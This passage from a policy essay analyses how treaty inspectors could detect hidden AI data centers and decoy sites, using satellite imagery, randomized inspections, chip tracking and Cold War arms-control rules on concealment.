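
0.5⁸ ≈ 0.4 percent

On average, more than 99 of 100 real cooling units would appear to run at least once. If 30 never did, they would be either fake or reserved for a part of the building that wasn't yet in use. Images from the hottest days are the most useful because a site needs the most cooling then.

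The owner could respond by running the fans on the false units. If each unit has 24 fans that use 1.5 kilowatts apiece, running all 30 units would take about 1.1 megawatts, roughly 1 percent of the site's IT power. The analyst could then look for units whose fans turn but whose surfaces stay cool, and the owner could add heaters. Each step costs the owner more and adds another detail to get wrong, but a determined owner could keep countering the analyst's checks for some time.

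Images of fans don't help with cooling units that are out of view. The analyst would have to look for large louvers, warm exhaust or pipes leading off the site, and might do better to ask for an inspection. Inspectors could follow the pipes, read the electricity meters and count the chips. They could also ask the operator to switch on the suspicious units, then measure how much heat the units remove.

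### Dividing inspections between real and false sites

Decoys matter less when checking them takes few resources. General John Jumper, who commanded American air forces in Europe during the Kosovo war, dismissed complaints about wasted weapons by saying there were "plenty of bombs for decoys". Inspectors are unlikely to have enough visits to waste any on decoys.

Inspectors need to visit some unconvincing sites as well as convincing ones. If a builder expected them to visit only the most convincing sites, it would put the computers in one that looked like a poor decoy. Inspectors need to choose the unconvincing sites at random so that the builder can't predict which ones they will skip.

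Suppose analysts have found ten suspicious sites and know that one of them hides computers. Four are convincing and have enough power for 100 MW of computing. The other six look crude and could support only 50 MW. Inspectors can visit four sites per year, and a visit to the right one always exposes it. For any site the builder might choose:

Computing expected to stay hidden = site capacity × (1 − chance of a visit)

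The builder will pick whichever type of site makes this number larger. The inspectors' best plan is to make the two types equally attractive:

100 × (1 − chance for a convincing site) = 50 × (1 − chance for a crude site)

If the inspectors can make four visits a year among the ten sites, the solution gives each convincing site a 62.5 percent chance of a visit and each crude one a 25 percent chance. They would visit two convincing and two crude sites in some years, and three convincing and one crude in others.

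| Plan for four visits | Chance of a visit, convincing site | Chance of a visit, crude site | Builder's best choice | Computing expected to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing sites only | 100 percent | 0 percent | Crude site | 50 MW |
| All sites equally | 40 percent | 40 percent | Convincing site | 60 MW |
| Best mixture | 62.5 percent | 25 percent | Either | 37.5 MW |

By the same method, one more convincing false site would raise the computing expected to stay hidden from 37.5 to about 41 MW, and ten more crude ones would raise it to about 44 MW. A state would therefore need many cheap, crude decoys to gain much. Each convincing decoy adds more than a crude one but costs far more to build.

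Satellite images can improve the inspectors' odds without a visit, but only if they show what a site could hold. A poor imitation of a data center might still contain computers, so looking fake is not a good reason to rule a site out. A power line that could carry only a few megawatts is a much better reason, provided the site has no other source of power. If analysts could rule out three of the six crude sites by their power supply, the computing expected to stay hidden would fall from 37.5 to 30 MW with the same four visits.

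## Expert assessments and treaty rules on concealment

The number of suspicious sites that inspectors would face depends on how large a data center a state can hide. Specialists give different answers, partly because they have different sizes of data center in mind.

### Keeping a gigawatt secret

The most confident judgment is about the largest sites. In 2025, Epoch AI wrote that a gigawatt-scale data center would be substantially harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project. Its main reasons were that thousands of people from many organizations work on such a site (Abilene had about 3,000 workers in July 2025) and that the cooling equipment is big enough to recognize from orbit.

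The first reason is strongest where workers can talk freely. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and Iraq's enrichment program stayed secret for about nine years with roughly 27,000 workers. A government that used military construction crews could probably keep 3,000 people quiet for a while.

The second reason assumes that AI data centers need outdoor cooling equipment. Epoch AI explains in a note that AI chips are packed so densely that blowing air out of the sides of the building isn't enough. But Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which now has more than a gigawatt of IT power by Epoch AI's own later estimate, cools most of its buildings with outside air and no external units. Companies usually put their cooling equipment outdoors, but this is not physically necessary.

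A hidden one-gigawatt data center also needs electricity, which is a bigger obstacle in some countries than in others. By Epoch AI's figures, 30 GW is about 2.5 percent of China's average power generation, 5 percent of America's and 90 percent of Britain's. One gigawatt would therefore be less than 0.1 percent of China's generation but 3 percent of Britain's. An outsider studying national electricity statistics might notice the extra demand in Britain but almost certainly not in China.

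### Checking a known site and finding an unknown one

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because the type of chip, the number of chips and the power consumption are difficult to extract from them. The Federation accepts that satellite images can't show chips, but replies that they can still confirm what a company has built, show how construction is going and support broad estimates of capacity.

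The record of public trackers supports Heim and Pilz on chips. Epoch AI nearly halved its estimate of computing capacity at Huawei's Wuhu site after changing its assumptions about the chips inside, but barely changed its power estimate. Heim and Pilz seem too pessimistic about power, at least about how much a site could use rather than how much it is using today.

The Federation's reply doesn't help much with hidden sites, though. Its report covers data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW, mostly at known locations, and describes automated detection as still mainly an idea. The two sides disagree about how useful images are for measuring a known site, but neither expects images alone to find a secret one.

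The Federation recommends satellite imagery as one element in verifying future AI agreements and cites the IAEA, which has its own imagery team for nuclear inspections, as a precedent. The precedent fits declared sites best because IAEA analysts can compare images with what a state has told the agency about its nuclear facilities, and inspectors can then visit to resolve discrepancies.

Five of the eight proposals for AI agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* combine satellite surveillance with challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that another party considers suspicious. These include proposals by Wasil and colleagues (2024) and by Baker and colleagues (2025). Under such a system, a satellite image only has to justify a visit, which takes much less evidence than proving a violation.

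### How small a site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten give the most explicit estimate of what a state could hide. They divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding hidden computing. For each task they look for a "breaking point", the data center size below which the available methods fail.

Some experts expect the search for hidden computing to fail first as data centers get smaller. Inspectors can track chips one by one from the factory, so smaller data centers don't make the first two tasks fundamentally harder. But a smaller data center has less cooling equipment, uses less electricity and employs fewer people, so it leaves fewer clues of every kind.

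| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Others with a similar power draw | Koopmanschap and Barten's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cryptocurrency mines and heavy industry | Difficult to hide, but a hidden site can't be ruled out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide, plus factories and cryptocurrency mines | Mostly detectable if nobody hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, plus hospitals, hotels and cold stores | Hard to tell from ordinary buildings |
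| 100 | 0.1 MW | Millions of American businesses | No distinctive sign visible from outside |

The counts of data centers come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, who thought their figure for sites above 10 MW was probably too low. The United States also had 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,300 MW, or 75 MW each on average. A steady load of 10 MW in an electricity record therefore isn't enough to identify an AI site.

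Other monitoring methods also have limits. Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures from the side, but they see only the outside of a building and need access to the country's airspace. Tracking electricity use requires the utility's help, and a site can avoid it by running its own generators. Intercepting internet traffic reveals little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the data center.

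Vibration sensors in the ground might detect machinery in a tunnel, where it is hidden from cameras. But someone has to place them near the suspected site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are impractical for searching a whole country. Mounting the machinery on dampers could also prevent the sensors from detecting it.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining satellite images with electricity records, and treat the two as independent. That seems right for a data center in a plain warehouse, where the building looks normal but its electricity use doesn't. It is less true for a data center inside a power station, which could hide both the building's appearance and its electricity use.

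The 10,000 figure is based on Joshua Clymer's classifier, and the judgment about deliberate hiding has even less evidence behind it. Koopmanschap and Barten say that active concealment is under-investigated and that their range is very uncertain. The phrase "can't be ruled out" also gives no estimate of how likely hiding is to succeed. The best support for the upper part of the range may be the Lefdal mine in Norway, which can supply 80 MW to computers inside a mountain, though its owners advertise the site.

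### The effect of the treaty limit

Whether a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents matters depends on what an agreement prohibits. Four of the eight proposals limit the total number of operations used to train one model. The strictest limit is 10²⁴ operations, in a 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Another proposal sets the limit at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

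The time a hidden site would need to break such a limit is:

Time = training limit ÷ (number of H100-equivalents × useful operations per second)

The table assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for each H100-equivalent, about 40 percent of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Training limit | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
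| 10²⁵ operations | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A 1 MW site, which satellites would probably miss, could exceed the strictest limit in a month, while even a 10 MW site would need eight years to exceed the loosest. Satellites could therefore help much more in enforcing a loose limit than a strict one. But better training methods let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations, so negotiators would probably have to tighten a loose limit over time.

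Some proposals also require licensing or monitoring of much smaller clusters. The 2025 draft starts at 16 H100 chips, which fit in two servers. Two others start at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, or roughly 50 and 500 H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision. Regulators could not use overhead sensors to enforce rules at that scale.

### Counting missing chips

Chip records offer another way to estimate the most a state could be hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to a mix of small known companies and unknown owners. They expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this number as a rough upper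 bound on the size of a hidden cluster, since it can't contain more chips than are missing.

The bound is loose, since a million chips would need roughly a gigawatt or more. It could also fail if a company acting for its government reported working chips as broken and scrapped, or moved chips to a secret site and remained their owner on paper, since knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. It could fail, too, if a state made chips in secret, because a total based on known production would leave them out.

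The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote a scenario in which the United States and China agree to license chips, is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in giant data centers that are hard to hide and customer records would lead to the rest. If they found the same share of 20.2 million chips, about 300,000 would stay missing, enough for several hidden sites of tens of megawatts each. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

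*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centers. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so there are few places to watch. Developers are also getting better at distributed training, in which several data centers work together. A state could then divide a large training run among sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, and these sites would be harder to find than one big one.

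Chip tracking reduces the need for satellite imagery but doesn't remove it, because tracking works best for chips made after an agreement begins. For the millions of chips already sold, inspectors would have to start with owners' declarations, and imagery is one of the few ways to look for anything the declarations omit.

### A military complex near Beijing

Imagery cannot settle some suspicions. In January 2025, the Financial Times reported that China was building a military command center southwest of Beijing. AsiaNews (2025), summarizing that report, describes a site of about 600 hectares (1,500 acres), some 30 km from the capital, where large-scale construction began in mid-2024. Military experts thought the deep holes there were for bunkers.

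Newsmax's *US Intel* (2025) quotes Renny Babiarz, a former US government imagery analyst, who cautiously described to the newspaper "several possible underground facilities linked via possible underground passageways". Asia Times repeats the newspaper's findings, but both accounts rely on the same report, so they don't independently confirm it.

Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, went further and suggested that the complex could hide a data center for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The military purpose would explain the tight security, the underground halls would be hidden from satellites, and a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat.

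Webster supports the idea by comparing the complex with Meta's planned campus in Louisiana, which he puts at 92 acres. That figure appears to be the 4 million square feet of floor space Meta first announced, while the land covers more than 2,000 acres. Abilene, at 875 acres, is a better comparison, and the Beijing site would still be large enough.

The lake is less promising. Warm water loses very roughly 40 watts per square meter for each degree it is above its normal temperature. If a gigawatt of heat went into a lake of 1 square kilometer, the eventual warming would be:

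1,000,000,000 ÷ (1,000,000 × 40) = 25°C

A thermal satellite would almost certainly detect that. Even 100 MW of heat would warm the lake by 2.5°C, and an analyst could compare its temperature with that of nearby lakes.

Webster says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, and adds that a government with a covert program would try to conceal any. The lack of evidence therefore does little to weaken the theory, since analysts might find none whether or not such a program existed.

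Imagery could still help rule out the largest sites. A gigawatt data center would need new high-voltage lines or a power plant, so if neither appeared over several years, a site of that size would be very unlikely. A data center using tens of megawatts would be much harder to rule out, because a large command center might need that much power anyway. Inspectors could settle the question in a day, but a wartime command center is among the places a government would be least likely to let them enter.

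### Bans on deliberate concealment

The United States and the Soviet Union had similar suspicions about each other's missiles and agreed on rules about what each could cover. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in 1972, one limiting missile defenses and the other freezing the number of long-range missile launchers. Neither allowed inspections, so each side relied on its own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means.

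Both agreements banned interference with the other side's national technical means. They also banned deliberate concealment measures that impeded verification, but did not require changes to current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could therefore keep doing so.

The two countries soon disagreed over what counted as "deliberate" concealment. In 1973, the United States began placing prefabricated shelters of about 250 square meters over its Minuteman missile silos while strengthening the silos. The Soviet Union complained to the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled such disputes. American officials replied that the shelters protected the work from the weather and that crews had used smaller ones since 1962. In 1977, the United States reduced the shelters' size by almost half.

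Each side complained about the other. American officials objected to an increase in Soviet concealment during 1974 and later concluded that the practice had stopped expanding. Neither side had to prove what the other intended. Both had an interest in preserving the agreements, and a private forum let them change their behavior without admitting a violation.

SALT II, signed in 1979, repeated the ban on deliberate concealment and added that neither side could use shelters over missile silos if they impeded verification. This avoided the argument about motives, because a shelter that blocked the view broke the rule even if its only purpose was to keep out rain. The treaty never entered into force, although both governments said for several years that they would respect its limits.

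SALT II also counted launchers by type, because a satellite could photograph a silo but not count the warheads on the missile inside. If a type of launcher had held missiles tested with multiple warheads, every launcher of that type counted as holding a multiple-warhead missile. At Derazhnya and Pervomaisk in Ukraine, silos for single-warhead missiles looked like silos for multiple-warhead missiles, and the Soviet Union agreed to count them all in the more heavily restricted group.

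### Opening roofs on request

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned concealment and also required the parties to uncover equipment. It prohibited American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. One of the banned Soviet missiles, the SS-20, resembled the SS-25, a longer-range mobile missile that the treaty allowed. Crews kept SS-25 launchers in garages with sliding roofs, which might also have hidden a few SS-20s.

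The treaty let the United States name an SS-25 base and ask for a display. Within six hours, the Soviet Union had to open the roofs of all the launcher garages there and drive the missiles into the open. The roofs had to stay open and the missiles in place until 12 hours after the request. The United States could make six requests a year, for one base at a time. The arrangement was limited to three years at most, but the 1991 START treaty included a similar one.

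The side making the request chose the base and the time, so it could ensure that a satellite would be overhead. Six hours was also too short to move a base's missiles far without being noticed. The treaty still allowed ordinary covers and environmental shelters within a base, as long as the owner could remove them when asked.

An open garage showed the other side almost everything it needed to know, but opening a cover at a data center would reveal less. Analysts could count the cooling units underneath and improve their power estimate. They still would not see the chips, which are indoors.

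### Concealment in AI treaty proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in the eight proposals into 34 categories, from tamper-proof cameras to monitoring where AI researchers work. None of the categories is a ban on deliberate concealment or a duty to uncover equipment. The comparison covers only enforcement and verification measures, so a draft could still include such a clause as a general obligation. But these proposals focus more on controlling known chips than on keeping buildings visible.

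The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would require owners to move their chips to monitored facilities. If inspectors couldn't verify what the chips were doing, operators would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Under a rule like this, a secret cluster above the threshold is a violation whatever its building looks like, so nobody has to prove that the owner meant to conceal it.

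The draft relies on satellites, aircraft, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers, interviews and challenge inspections to find the cluster in the first place. A rule against covers would help at this stage, because an unexplained cover could justify a visit even if analysts had no other evidence of computers inside.

### Possible rules for data centers

Negotiators could easily write a general ban on deliberate concealment, but it would be hard to apply because owners enclose cooling for several ordinary reasons and would nearly always have an innocent explanation. If negotiators copied the SALT I exception for current practices, Amazon's standard buildings would probably be exempt, and a state could use the same design for a hidden site.

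A rule modeled on SALT II could instead ban covers over cooling equipment at any site above a threshold such as 10 MW. The rule would be clear but expensive for some owners. Adding chillers at Amazon's three large AI sites in Indiana and Mississippi could increase their power demand by roughly 400 to 550 MW.

Declared designs would be cheaper. The owner would register the plans of each standard building, including air openings and the maximum power it could cool. Every building of that design would then count at its maximum, as similar-looking silos did under SALT II. Twenty copies of a 57 MW Amazon hall would count as 1,140 MW even if half were empty. An owner who wanted a lower count could invite inspectors to confirm it.

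An agreement might also require owners to give notice before they put a roof on a large hall and to leave it open until satellites had taken a clear picture. Analysts could then record the floors, pipes and rows for racks. This would delay construction by days or weeks, and it would not reveal changes made after the roof was on.

A treaty could also require operators to run their equipment on request. If they had to switch on every cooling unit within six hours, a thermal satellite could record which ones warmed up. This would expose crude dummy units at a declared site, but it would not reveal working units that were out of view.

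These rules apply to sites that a state has declared. The main tool for undeclared sites would be a challenge inspection. A complete list of declared sites would make it easier to decide where to send inspectors. If a building with chillers and generators wasn't on the list, analysts would only have to show that it looked like a data center, not that it was an AI data center.

### Security and commercial secrecy

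The most serious objection to visible cooling is that it makes a data center easier to attack. Outdoor chillers are fragile, and the computers have to shut down soon after cooling fails. The United Arab Emirates, which is considering underground halls after the Iranian drone strikes, would have little reason to sign an agreement that required exposed equipment.

Permanent instruments could replace overhead imagery at such sites. Electricity meters and sensors in the cooling pipes would measure power more accurately than counting fans, and the owner could keep the concrete roof. However, the other parties would then depend on access that the owner could withdraw, whereas they can use satellites without the owner's permission.

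Companies worry instead that inspectors could learn how many chips they have, who their customers are and what they are training. Some of this is already public in the United States, where air permits list generators and SpaceX's securities filing described the chips at Colossus 2, but inspectors inside a data hall could learn much more.

Scher and Thiergart describe a less intrusive option in which chips report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show roughly where it was, without requiring a visit or revealing the exact site. But each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity, and someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Current chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments could trust this method, whereas inspectors could start counting chips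 immediately.

Military sites are the hardest case, because a rival could use challenge inspections to look inside command posts and weapons plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, addresses this through managed access. The inspected state can cover sensitive equipment, switch off computer screens and limit inspectors to randomly chosen rooms, but it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, which suggests that states have strong political reasons not to request one, even though they have the right.

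Data centers may suit managed access better than chemical plants, because inspectors first need to know how much power a building uses. At a site like the Beijing complex, they could measure the electricity on the incoming lines from outside the fence. A reading of 5 MW would rule out a large data center running on grid power at that time. The inspectors would also have to check for generators on the site and stay long enough that the operator couldn't switch the computers off until they left.
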